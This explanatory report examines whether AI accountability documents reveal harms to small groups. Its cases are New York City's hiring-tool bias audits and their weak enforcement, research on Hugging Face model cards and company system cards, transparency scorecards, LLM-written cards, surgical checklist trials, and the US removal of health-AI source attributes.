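They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. The share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28%. But the research they reviewed suggested that this was unlikely to hold either, since people who decline to answer may differ from those who do. For Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants, who were often very few or absent in the known data, even a small number of unknowns meant that the ratio could take almost any value.

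Both calculations allow for the possibility that the tool selected all the unknown applicants or none of them. The employer knows how many it selected, but the law doesn't require the auditor to report this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws should. Suppose the tool selected 30 of the 60 unknown applicants in the example. The group's ratio would then be lowest if all 30 rejected applicants belonged to it and none of the selected ones did:

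[20 / (40 + 30)] / 0.50 = 0.57

It would be highest in the opposite case, where the group's rate is 50/70. The table compares the three sets of bounds, with the reference rate held at 50%.

| Assumption about the 60 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any number belong to the group, and the tool may have selected all or none of them | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Any number belong to the group, and the tool selected exactly 30 of the 60 | 0.57 | 1.43 |
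| Six belong to the group (10%, its share of known applicants), and the tool may have selected all or none of them | 0.87 | 1.13 |

Adding one figure to each audit would therefore narrow the widest range by over a quarter without anyone guessing a person's race. That still wouldn't be enough to determine whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

### Audits labelled as passed

Some auditors set their own pass marks, although the law has none. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, even where demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on any standard. Another audit used only test data and presented its results on a dashboard coloured green, yellow and red, on which every result was green.

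One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit didn't show how many applicants were in each group or whether any had missing information.

An auditor may find failures even if none are published. An employer that receives a bad result can stop using the tool, which leaves it nothing to publish, or keep using it and illegally withhold the audit. Either way, the public sees only the better results. This selection makes it hard to interpret the share of published audits with low ratios, and even harder to interpret a label of "passed".

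Groves and colleagues also interviewed auditors who worked under the law, and Gerchick and colleagues report that these auditors had serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed. The auditors worried that vague rules would let dishonest companies choose favourable data or comply in form only. The law gives auditors no right of access to the system or its records, so an auditor may know that the data is inadequate and have no better option than to calculate ratios from it.

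### Employers that published nothing

Most employers seem to have published no audit at all. An early search by Fleischer-Black, reported in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found public results from only five companies. Wright and colleagues then recruited 155 students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

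These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that the software doesn't influence its decisions enough for the law to apply. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have posted a report that the students didn't find. It might also have commissioned an audit and illegally withheld the results. Outsiders can confirm that some employers comply but can't establish that the others don't, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

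Employers also have a financial reason to avoid publishing. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring one. No federal agency has promised to protect employers who disclose such figures. An employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool avoids both the expense of an audit and the risk of publishing damaging evidence.

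### What the State Comptroller found

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Its web page on the law invites people to report employers that skipped the audit, the published summary or the notice. The department's guidance asks them to give the tool's name and type. A rejected applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either, or even that the employer used a tool.

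In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer instead. DCI carries out audits under the law, including the HireVue audits with silent duplicates.

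The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted their results. When judging possible violations, the department did not use its own workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although both were available.

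The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had at least tried to comply. The review couldn't show how many other companies used a covered tool and published no audit, which may be the larger problem.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because the department relies on complaints to find violations and rarely receives them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

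Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that it permits proactive enforcement. The department's review of 32 companies suggests that it can at least examine what employers publish. Finding out how an unlisted employer weighs a score would require much more, such as interviews and internal records.

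The department's approach changed in 2026, but the audit rules did not, and the city's rules page still listed the 2023 version that summer. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Samuel Levine, the new commissioner, wants to rely on enforcing existing laws. By November, the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm names algorithmic decisions as one of the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. These changes should make it easier to catch an employer that skips a step, but an employer can still follow every step and publish an uninformative audit.

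### Faults in the law and breaches of it

Better enforcement can correct only faults that break a rule. The table separates these from faults the rules allow. Several of the proposed repairs come from Gerchick and colleagues.

| Problem | Does it break the rules? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The employer decides privately that its tool isn't covered | Only if the employer has misapplied the definition | Make employers register their hiring tools and explain how they use them |
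| Results mix several employers and jobs | No | Require separate results, using each employer's real cut-off |
| Test data consists of random scores | Probably not, if the auditor explains it | Set standards for test data |
| A group of 199 has no impact ratio | No, if the summary gives its size, its rate and the reason | Base exclusions on the number of people, and print an interval |
| A low ratio leads to no change | Not this law, though the tool may break discrimination law | Require an explanation or further investigation |
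| Researchers couldn't find the date of first use for 86% of audits | Yes, if the employer left it out | Use a standard form and check it |
| At least one impact ratio is above 1 in 54% of audits | Apparently, since the rule compares each group with the most selected one | Specify the comparison group more clearly |
| Researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 | Only if the employer kept using the tool without a new audit | Keep all audits in a public archive |

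Some breaches of the law, such as forgetting to publish the date of first use, would be harmless to applicants. Meanwhile, an employer may comply with the law while averaging results across hundreds of jobs, which can hide problems in some of them. An inspector who counts violations will tend to find the missing date and overlook the misleading average. Improving compliance without changing the required calculations could therefore produce many more audits that miss the same problems.

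Some of the proposed fixes would also conflict with each other. Reporting results separately for each employer and job would leave more groups too small to test. A fixed pass mark would give employers a reason to pool or select test data until they reached it. The city would probably have to tighten the data requirements before a pass mark would be useful.

The law has still produced evidence that the public didn't have before. Gerchick and colleagues have released a combined dataset of the published results, so other researchers can compare tools and auditors. The department added the requirement to report the number of unknown applicants only in the final version of its rule, and without that number nobody could have calculated the bounds. The racial and intersectional breakdowns also mattered, because none of the ratios comparing only men with women in these audits fell below 0.8.

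The law also created a market for independent auditors and gave them a reason to develop their methods. But Wright and colleagues conclude that, because so many employers publish nothing, researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

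## What model cards report and leave out

New York's hiring law specifies which figures employers must publish, but most model cards are voluntary, and developers decide what goes into them. The original template included results by group and by combinations of groups, so a developer who followed it would reveal many of the failures that averages hide. Several research teams have examined large numbers of cards to find out what developers actually report.

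### 32,000 cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share trained AI models, and it encourages them to attach a card to each one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 74,970 models that were on the site on 1 October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to identify the sections in each card by searching for keywords.

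| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but fewer than one in five wrote a recognisable section on its limitations. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, most cards had no such section. The true share of cards with one may be somewhat higher, since software can miss a section with an unusual heading. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 97 different headings for information about usage in a sample of 100 cards.

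Liang and colleagues also sorted the sentences in each section by topic. Among the limitations sections, 30.1% (only about 5% of all cards) discussed problems with the data, such as bias or poor coverage. A similar share discussed limits of the model itself, including routine ones such as its maximum input length. In the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model for clinical diagnosis.

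Evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set. Liang and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results broken down by sex, race and age.

### Popular models in 2026

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety. These figures are much higher than the earlier study's, but they don't show how much cards have improved since 2022, because that study also covered obscure models and defined its sections differently.

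Chae and colleagues then searched the documentation for keywords linked to the risks in a NIST framework. They found at least one keyword about information security for 288 models, and at least one about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256. Only 183 had a keyword about harmful bias or homogenisation, so nearly two-thirds of these very popular models had none. Even a model whose card said "We have not tested this model for bias" would presumably be counted among the 183.

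A model's popularity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how many of these keywords its documentation contained. The developer mattered more. Documentation for Meta and Google models contained many of the keywords, while documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Users therefore can't assume that a model with millions of downloads has thorough safety documentation.

In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 models and found that the most popular tenth had longer cards than the bottom 80%. This may not contradict the findings of Chae and colleagues, who compared only very popular models and counted safety keywords instead of total words. The extra length may have little to do with safety, because the cards of popular models also had more code examples and more links to software and research papers.

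Studies that graded what developers wrote found less encouraging results than keyword counts did. Mamirov and colleagues rated each topic in the 100 cards they reviewed as detailed, only mentioned or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) chose ten cards that were likely to be good. They picked five at random from those that earlier studies had praised and five from models trending on Hugging Face. They compared the cards with 43 ethical requirements drawn from 26 guidelines and other sources. All ten cards explained the quality of the data or the evaluation, but their developers tended to overlook fairness and users' autonomy.

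The cards also rarely described the factors that affect a model's accuracy, such as lighting or who is using it, even though the original template has a section for them. Cards may therefore be weakest in the section where edge-case harms would most naturally appear.

### Two ways to state a limitation

A developer can fill in every field of a model card and still give readers no information about edge cases. Chae and colleagues found that developers often relied on general warnings in safety sections, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how they had tested the model, which failures they had seen or what had caused them.

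These two invented statements illustrate the difference. Both describe a speech recognition model that clinics might use to take bookings by phone.

> Vague (invented): The model may perform less well for some speakers and may reflect biases in its training data.

A usable model card entry might read like this invented example: "In March 2026 we tested the model on 40 adults with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or slow, and 400 adults without a speech impairment. Everyone read the same 50 English sentences into a phone in a quiet room. The model got 31% of words wrong for the first group and 6% for the second. Individual error rates in the first group ranged from 9% to 74%. The model often cut people off when they paused. We did not test people who stammer, other languages or noisy rooms. Clinics should offer callers another way to book."

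The vague statement is true of nearly every speech model, and no test result could contradict it. It doesn't help a clinic decide whether to buy the software. With the second statement, the clinic knows that some callers probably won't be able to book, and the developer's engineers know to check how the model handles pauses. Another team could repeat the test to see whether the figures are wrong.

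The range of error rates matters as well as the average. A model that gets 9% of someone's words wrong may only be annoying, but one that gets 74% wrong is useless to them. Even the usable statement has gaps, since 40 people can't represent everyone with dysarthria, but a reader can see roughly where those gaps are.

Vague statements are common partly because a general warning takes a minute to write, while recruiting 40 people with a particular speech impairment for testing takes time and money. The warning also gives the developer some protection against complaints that users weren't warned.

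### Bias, language and disability in system cards

Leading AI companies publish much longer documents with their major models, often called system cards, which cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, came out in September and is more than 200 pages long. The table shows roughly how much space some topics get, measured from one heading to the next.

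| Topic | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Alignment, including deception and other misbehaviour by the model | 49 |
| Capabilities | 40 |
| Severe risks, such as help with biological weapons | 31 |
| The possible welfare of the model itself | 27 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
| Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating | 4 |
| Bias Benchmark for Question Answering | 3 |
| Political bias | 2 |
| Performance in different languages (part of capabilities) | 2 |

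No heading in the table of contents mentions disability, but the bias benchmark does include questions about disabled people. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes, which is different from testing how well the model works for disabled users. A model that avoids stereotypes about deaf people, for example, may still misunderstand a deaf user whose first language is a sign language and whose written English is unusual.

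On its own, the introduction's sentence "Output quality varies by language" is vague, because it doesn't specify which languages or how large the differences are. The later pages on languages are more specific and cover two benchmarks, one of them devoted to Indian languages. Both consist of multiple-choice questions, so a good score is only weak evidence that the model would, for example, respond well to a suicidal person writing in Telugu.

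The card's four-page summary lists bias among several areas covered by a set of safety tests but gives no separate result for it. Anthropic's summaries for two earlier releases, in June 2026, are equally brief. The company reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed "similarly" to previous models on prompts about bias and several other subjects, and said the same of Sonnet 5. These comparisons help show whether performance has got worse, but they show little about a small group that the earlier models already served badly.

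Other companies' documents also seem to concentrate on risks other than harms to small groups. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documentation for five leading models and described what each developer emphasised. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this included biological risks, cybersecurity and deception. For xAI's Grok 4.1, it included refusals and resistance to attack, and for Google's Gemini 3, training data, sustainability and safety evaluations. None of the five descriptions mentions bias, minority languages or disabled users, though the documents themselves may cover them.

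Page counts are a crude measure. Three pages with results for every relevant group would be worth more than 30 pages of generalities, and a company can reasonably argue that a model capable of helping someone build a weapon needs a long section on weapons. But a system card has no page limit, so a company can include a test with disabled users without cutting anything about weapons. The main constraints are the cost of running that test and the question of which groups to choose for a product that people use for almost everything.

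### What the scorecards reward

Outside pressure might persuade companies to report more. The best-known attempt to apply it is a yearly index that scores developers on 100 transparency indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The average had been 58 the year before, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers had changed the indicators and scored some companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they also set stricter standards for several indicators.

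Companies tended to disclose that they had evaluated their models' capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. That weakens any claim about a small group, because nobody else can check whether the result depends on the people or prompts the company chose.

None of the 100 indicators is specifically about how well a model works for different groups of people. One covers which languages the training data contains, but not how well the model serves speakers of each language. The 2025 edition also merged the categories for risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one category called risks. A company could presumably do well in that category by reporting thoroughly on cyberattacks and weapons.

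Mamirov and colleagues' scorecard gives fairness and bias only three points out of 100. Cyber risk gets five, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together get another five. A developer that published nothing about fairness could score 97. Neither accessibility nor performance across languages has an entry of its own.

Puhlfürß and colleagues left accessibility out of their 43 requirements because they considered it a matter for whole AI systems, not for models. That is reasonable for researchers, but if a model's developer leaves accessibility to the product team, and the product team relies on the model card, disabled users may not appear in anyone's documentation. None of these three instruments would clearly expose the omission.

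### Cards written by language models

Because many model cards are missing or sparse, researchers have tried to get language models to write them. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes two tools, both tested on 48 models. One rearranges an existing card to fit the standard template, and the other writes a new card from a model's files and research paper.

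Of the 48 newly written cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section each. The generated text closely resembled the human-written cards overall, but less so in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. These are good results, though the test conditions were favourable. All 48 models were popular and already had cards with at least 1,000 words of description, and the tool depended heavily on having a research paper, which an obscure model with no card may well lack.

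Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, assembled a much larger test, based on 2,541 sets of documents about AI models and datasets. One of their measures is completeness, which compares a generated card with a carefully prepared reference card:

completeness = (fields filled in on both cards) / (fields filled in on the reference card)

If the reference card has 20 completed fields and the generated card has text in 18 of them, its completeness is 0.9 whatever the text contains. The vague statement about speech recognition would count as much as the usable one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had language models grade the content. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the sources, which suggests that a developer who rewards complete cards may get more unsupported statements.

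Three language models drafted the reference cards and agreed closely on the ethical considerations field. Zhang and colleagues attribute this agreement mainly to a lack of evidence in the sources. If a developer never tested a face recognition model on people with facial differences, rewriting the card will not produce an error rate for them.

Such tools could even make the problem harder to see. A fluent paragraph about possible bias looks like the result of an assessment, while a blank field at least shows readers that something may be missing. As a sensible safeguard, Toma and colleagues' rearranging tool puts "Not available" in any section for which the original card has no content.

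For an experiment on downloads, one of Liang's co-authors, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. Testing a model on a small group would usually take far longer, so writing was probably never the main obstacle to reporting such results.

Automation can improve model cards if it includes a measurement. In Liang and colleagues' study, 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and 542 of them got it from software that trains models and records the carbon emissions. A tool that automatically tested each model on several groups would similarly provide evidence where a card is otherwise blank, but it would need test data that included and labelled those groups.

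### Numbers and lived experience

For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 people who work on or campaign about technology. One was an engineer whose team was building software that runs a model and calculates figures for its model card. He disliked that different people might fill in the same card differently, and he wasn't sure whether the process needed a person at all.

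Engineers often regard ethics work as a chore, and one woman found that her team left the release paperwork to her because she had done it once. Numbers earn this work some respect by making it look more like real engineering. But Widder thinks that the more a company treats numbers as the proper way to express an ethical concern, the easier it becomes to dismiss someone who speaks from experience.

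One of Widder's interviewees was the only woman of colour on a team developing virtual reality software, which showed her white hands in place of her own. She asked for a choice of skin colours and a way to use the software with one hand, and cited research on why diversity would bring users back. When that failed, she described how it felt to use the product herself. Her colleagues told her that nobody had asked for these features. The team eventually made the hands grey.

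This is a good example of a company ignoring a fault that anyone could see by putting on the headset. It is weaker evidence against model cards, because no card was involved and the research she cited didn't persuade the team either. Interviews can show that such dismissals happen, but not how often they happen or whether model cards make them more common.

Widder proposes that developers keep measuring but adopt "humble technical practices", in which people who present numbers also make clear what the numbers can't capture. Besides listing the usual technical limitations, researchers would direct readers to other kinds of knowledge about the problem, treat people who live with it as experts, and give them a platform. Widder also points out that researchers get paid for collecting accounts of harm, while the people harmed often get nothing for providing them.

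Numbers let outsiders check a claim. A company can dismiss one person's complaint as a quirk much more easily than an error rate that other people can reproduce. Widder accepts much of this argument and calls *Gender Shades* crucial and powerful. Its figures on darker-skinned women reached the US Congress, whereas individual complaints about face recognition might never have done so.

But this reply supports only numbers that come with enough detail to check, which many cards lack. It also works less well for groups too small to have a meaningful failure rate, though a single one-handed user can show in a minute that a menu needs two hands. A model card could include both failure rates and reports from individual users. For example, an entry might read: "Two one-handed users told us they cannot open the menu. We confirmed the fault but do not know how many people it affects."

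## Whether checklists and documents change what people notice

A document can prevent harm if its writer notices a problem while filling it in, or if a reader learns of a problem from it and acts. For example, the developer of a phone booking system for clinics might reach a field for untested groups, realise that nobody has tried the system with people who stammer, and recruit some to test it. If she only records the gap, a clinic manager may still read the entry and decide to keep a receptionist on the phones.

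Even a sparse model card could have done some good if writing it led the developer to fix something, but no card does any good, however thorough, unless someone acts on it. To test whether writing a document changes what developers do, researchers would compare developers who fill one in with similar developers who don't. To test whether reading it changes what people do, they would have to find out who opened it and what those people then did differently.

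Few researchers have tested whether checklists or documents change what people notice. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) analysed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of such tools, which include documentation templates. Most of the evaluations focused on whether people found a tool usable, with much less attention to whether it changed the systems they built.

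### Engineers with and without a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) reports a study that came close to a controlled experiment. Boyd gave 23 participants a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it to solve a machine learning task. Eleven also received a datasheet. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the 12 without one.

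This result is encouraging, since engineers might well have ignored the datasheet. But the participants read a datasheet someone else had prepared, so the result is evidence that a datasheet can help readers notice more when they are about to build something and can still change course. It gives no evidence on whether writing a datasheet makes a dataset's creators notice more.

The study also measured what people said in front of a researcher. An engineer can remark that a dataset contains hardly any older women and still train a model on it, especially near a deadline. A datasheet can alert its reader only to what its author recorded or what its questions bring to mind. Someone who reads that a street dataset includes 500 wheelchair users may feel reassured and never ask whether any of them push themselves backwards.

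### Fairness toolkits and formal permission to object

A fairness toolkit is software that calculates differences between groups and offers methods for reducing them. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of these toolkits in *"Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?"*. They had 30 practitioners work on a machine learning model and compared their approaches, both between people and for the same person under different conditions. The toolkits could improve or worsen how practitioners dealt with harm, depending largely on the practitioners' backgrounds and the organisations they worked for.

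The same toolkit could help people notice some problems and miss others. A developer who has never thought about error rates by group learns about them from the toolkit's menu. A colleague who had been wondering whether the system should be built at all may run the available metrics, get acceptable numbers and drop the question. This second effect would be hard to detect by counting the problems people find, because a toolkit could raise that count while drawing attention away from problems it has no metric for.

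The fairness checklist that Madaio and colleagues designed with practitioners works partly by supporting people who have already noticed a problem. The practitioners described fairness work as ad hoc and dependent on individual advocates, and they thought a checklist could give those advocates formal backing. The woman on the virtual reality team in Widder's interviews, for example, had already noticed that the software needed two hands. If the team's checklist had included an item about one-handed use, her colleagues could not have replied that nobody had asked for it.

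Madaio and colleagues' study shows what practitioners wanted from a checklist and what they feared, including that teams would treat it as a formality. The study didn't test whether teams that used the checklist built fairer products.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Medicine has much better evidence on checklists, because hospitals record deaths. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a 19-item list at hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Staff went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room, and deaths fell by nearly half.

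Ontario later adopted surgical safety checklists across the province and required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after, and found no significant change.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
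|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the earlier one. If the checklist had cut deaths in the same proportion, Ontario's rate would have fallen to about 0.38%, or roughly 350 fewer deaths among the operations in the later period. The result is still compatible with a worthwhile benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death after adoption, relative to before, ran from 0.80 to 1.03.

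One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the form without the habits meant to go with it. A hospital can report that its staff completed the checklist even if one person ticked the boxes while everyone else was busy. In the eight-hospital study, local teams trained the staff, and the share of patients who received all six safety steps that researchers tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Urbach and colleagues suggested that more intensive team training or closer monitoring of compliance might have produced a larger effect in Ontario.

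However, the eight-hospital study may have overstated the benefit. It compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, with no control hospitals, so other improvements could account for some of the fall in deaths. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew about the study. Ontario's death rate was lower to begin with, which probably left less room for improvement. We can't tell from the two studies how much each of these factors mattered.

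The comparison with surgical checklists only partly applies to AI. Most items on the surgical list are actions already known to help, such as giving an antibiotic shortly before the incision or counting the sponges, and the difficulty is remembering to do them. People using a fairness checklist often have to discover something that nobody on the team knows yet, and a reminder to look for affected groups doesn't identify the group they have forgotten.

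Surgical checklists also differ from fairness checklists and model cards in how often they are completed, which matters particularly for rare cases. A surgical team goes through the list again for every patient, and several questions are about that patient, such as whether they have an allergy or an airway that will make breathing hard to manage. A patient with a very unusual allergy is therefore asked about allergies like anyone else. Developers usually complete a fairness checklist or model card once for a whole system, before they have met most of the people it will affect. In hiring, the nearest equivalent to the surgical checklist would be to ask every applicant whether anything about the test might prevent it from measuring their ability.

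Ontario's experience seems relevant to laws that require documentation. Organisations there widely adopted a procedure, and reported that they had, without a detectable improvement in the outcome it was meant to affect. Researchers could at least check that outcome, the death rate, but an agency that requires model cards and counts how many it receives will usually have no comparable measure.

### What regulators and civil society make of the documents

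The engineers in Boyd's study could act on what they read, but outsiders often can't. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people between July and October 2023. Thirteen worked in civil society, and the other six were lawyers or legal researchers who had dealt with AI regulation. All had experience informing AI policy and investigating how commercial systems affect people.

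In each hour-long session, the interviewee first described the questions an ideal document would answer. Next, they chose a real document, such as a Google model card or a Microsoft "transparency note", and thought aloud while reading it. They then discussed hypothetical scenarios and how companies might do better.

They thought the documents were valuable but had serious complaints. One was that the documents described models, when the harm comes from how models are used. A civil society researcher was glad that a model card addressed the uneven accuracy exposed by *Gender Shades*, but worried that inaccuracy would become the only harm anyone considered: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Another researcher found that Meta's account of how Instagram chooses posts gave only some of the rules. The researcher wanted the full list to work out which rule might harm which group,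 and suspected that companies picked mundane examples that would raise no alarm.

Others wanted to know about decisions that the documents left out, such as who had framed the problem, what incentives the developers had, and how much the company paid the people who labelled the data. An attorney suggested that it would be revealing to learn what problem a company thought it was solving, because sometimes it might not have had one in mind. That information would help a reader catch mistakes like predicting health costs instead of health needs.

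A researcher in Mexico criticised a transparency note for software that classifies text as positive or negative. The note illustrated the software's limitations with a tidy example. The researcher proposed a much better one, a slang phrase that contains an insult but is meant as a compliment. Readers who saw it would understand at once that the software might misjudge people who talk this way.

### Why noticing may not be enough

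Several interviewees doubted that they could do much with better documents. A civil society researcher said transparency is the demand that annoys the fewest people politically, and that it's often unclear what anyone does with the information afterwards. The same researcher admitted sometimes caring less about a problem because it was written down. Another interviewee read the sentiment software's limitations and thought they were so serious that disclosing them could not justify selling it.

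Interviewees also suspected that companies would publish documents about their well-developed, lower-risk models and say little about the ones that most needed scrutiny. If so, even attentive readers would spend their time on the wrong models. New York's published hiring audits may be selective in the same way.

The two routes can work against each other. Interviewees pointed out that a company's lawyers may not want it to record a possible harm, because the record would show that the company knew. A developer who expects only colleagues to read a checklist can write that the system probably fails people with tremors. If the checklist will be published, the legal department may reduce this to a warning that performance varies. Publication lets outsiders act, but it may also remove details they need. Some interviewees therefore wanted safe ways for companies to show unfinished models to civil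 society groups, which would get the candid version while the company could still change the product.

Kawakami and colleagues recorded what these readers believed but did not measure the documents' effects. They did not investigate whether any company had withheld a card for a dangerous model or whether any card had led a regulator to intervene. Sixteen of the 19 interviewees were based in the United States. The researchers all worked for a technology company at the time, and some people refused to take part for that reason. The harshest critics may therefore be missing, which makes it less likely that the complaints come only from people who were already hostile.

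### A label for predictive software in hospitals

The United States has run a large practical test of whether documents change what their readers notice. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all general hospitals outside the federal system use certified software. The HTI-1 rule added a requirement to explain predictive tools, such as those that warn of sepsis or estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Compliance was required from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

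Certified software that offered such a tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", in effect a model card. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes them as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage their tools' risks. In principle, a hospital with many patients from a small community could check whether the training data included people like them.

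In December 2025, a year after these requirements took effect, ONC proposed removing them. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and the removal takes effect on 28 December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or follow the associated risk-management practices.

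The office originally wanted to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but it ended up removing 14 and revising seven. It still stuck to its plan to remove model cards, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on that plan opposed it.

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that safe algorithms are a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The health department expects to save $1.55 billion from the whole package of cuts, so that figure doesn't show what the model cards cost.

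### California's objections

In February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded to the proposal in a letter, disputing four reasons that ONC had given at that stage (California Department of Justice, 2026).

| ONC's reason | California's reply | How far the reply succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, and no public evidence shows that anyone has opened one | Hospitals told the state that they struggle to assess vendors' tools; if the cards are hard to use, improve them | It shows a need for information, but not that the cards met it |
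| No published research shows that the cards helped hospitals evaluate or use AI | Support among providers is strong enough to keep trying | It offers no evidence of a benefit |
| Other technology companies selling health AI don't face the same duty | Certified software is so widely used that its standards influence the whole industry | It is a fair reason not to lower the standard, though the unequal treatment remains |
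| Removing the duty will encourage innovation | Shared test results can speed up development, and trusted tools will spread faster | Both sides are making predictions |

The best evidence from California comes from an inquiry the state opened in August 2022 into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased and had little insight into how it worked. Some had removed race from the data without checking whether this affected bias. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of care programmes had already shown why that check matters.

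The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. In 2025, the coalition collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90% rated transparency as important. Support was particularly high for publishing a model's limitations and for testing fairness across demographic groups. But people who join such a coalition are likely to care about these things, and their responses don't show whether they read the documents. The coalition's trial of model cards in 36 health systems could be more informative if it records what the health systems do with the cards.

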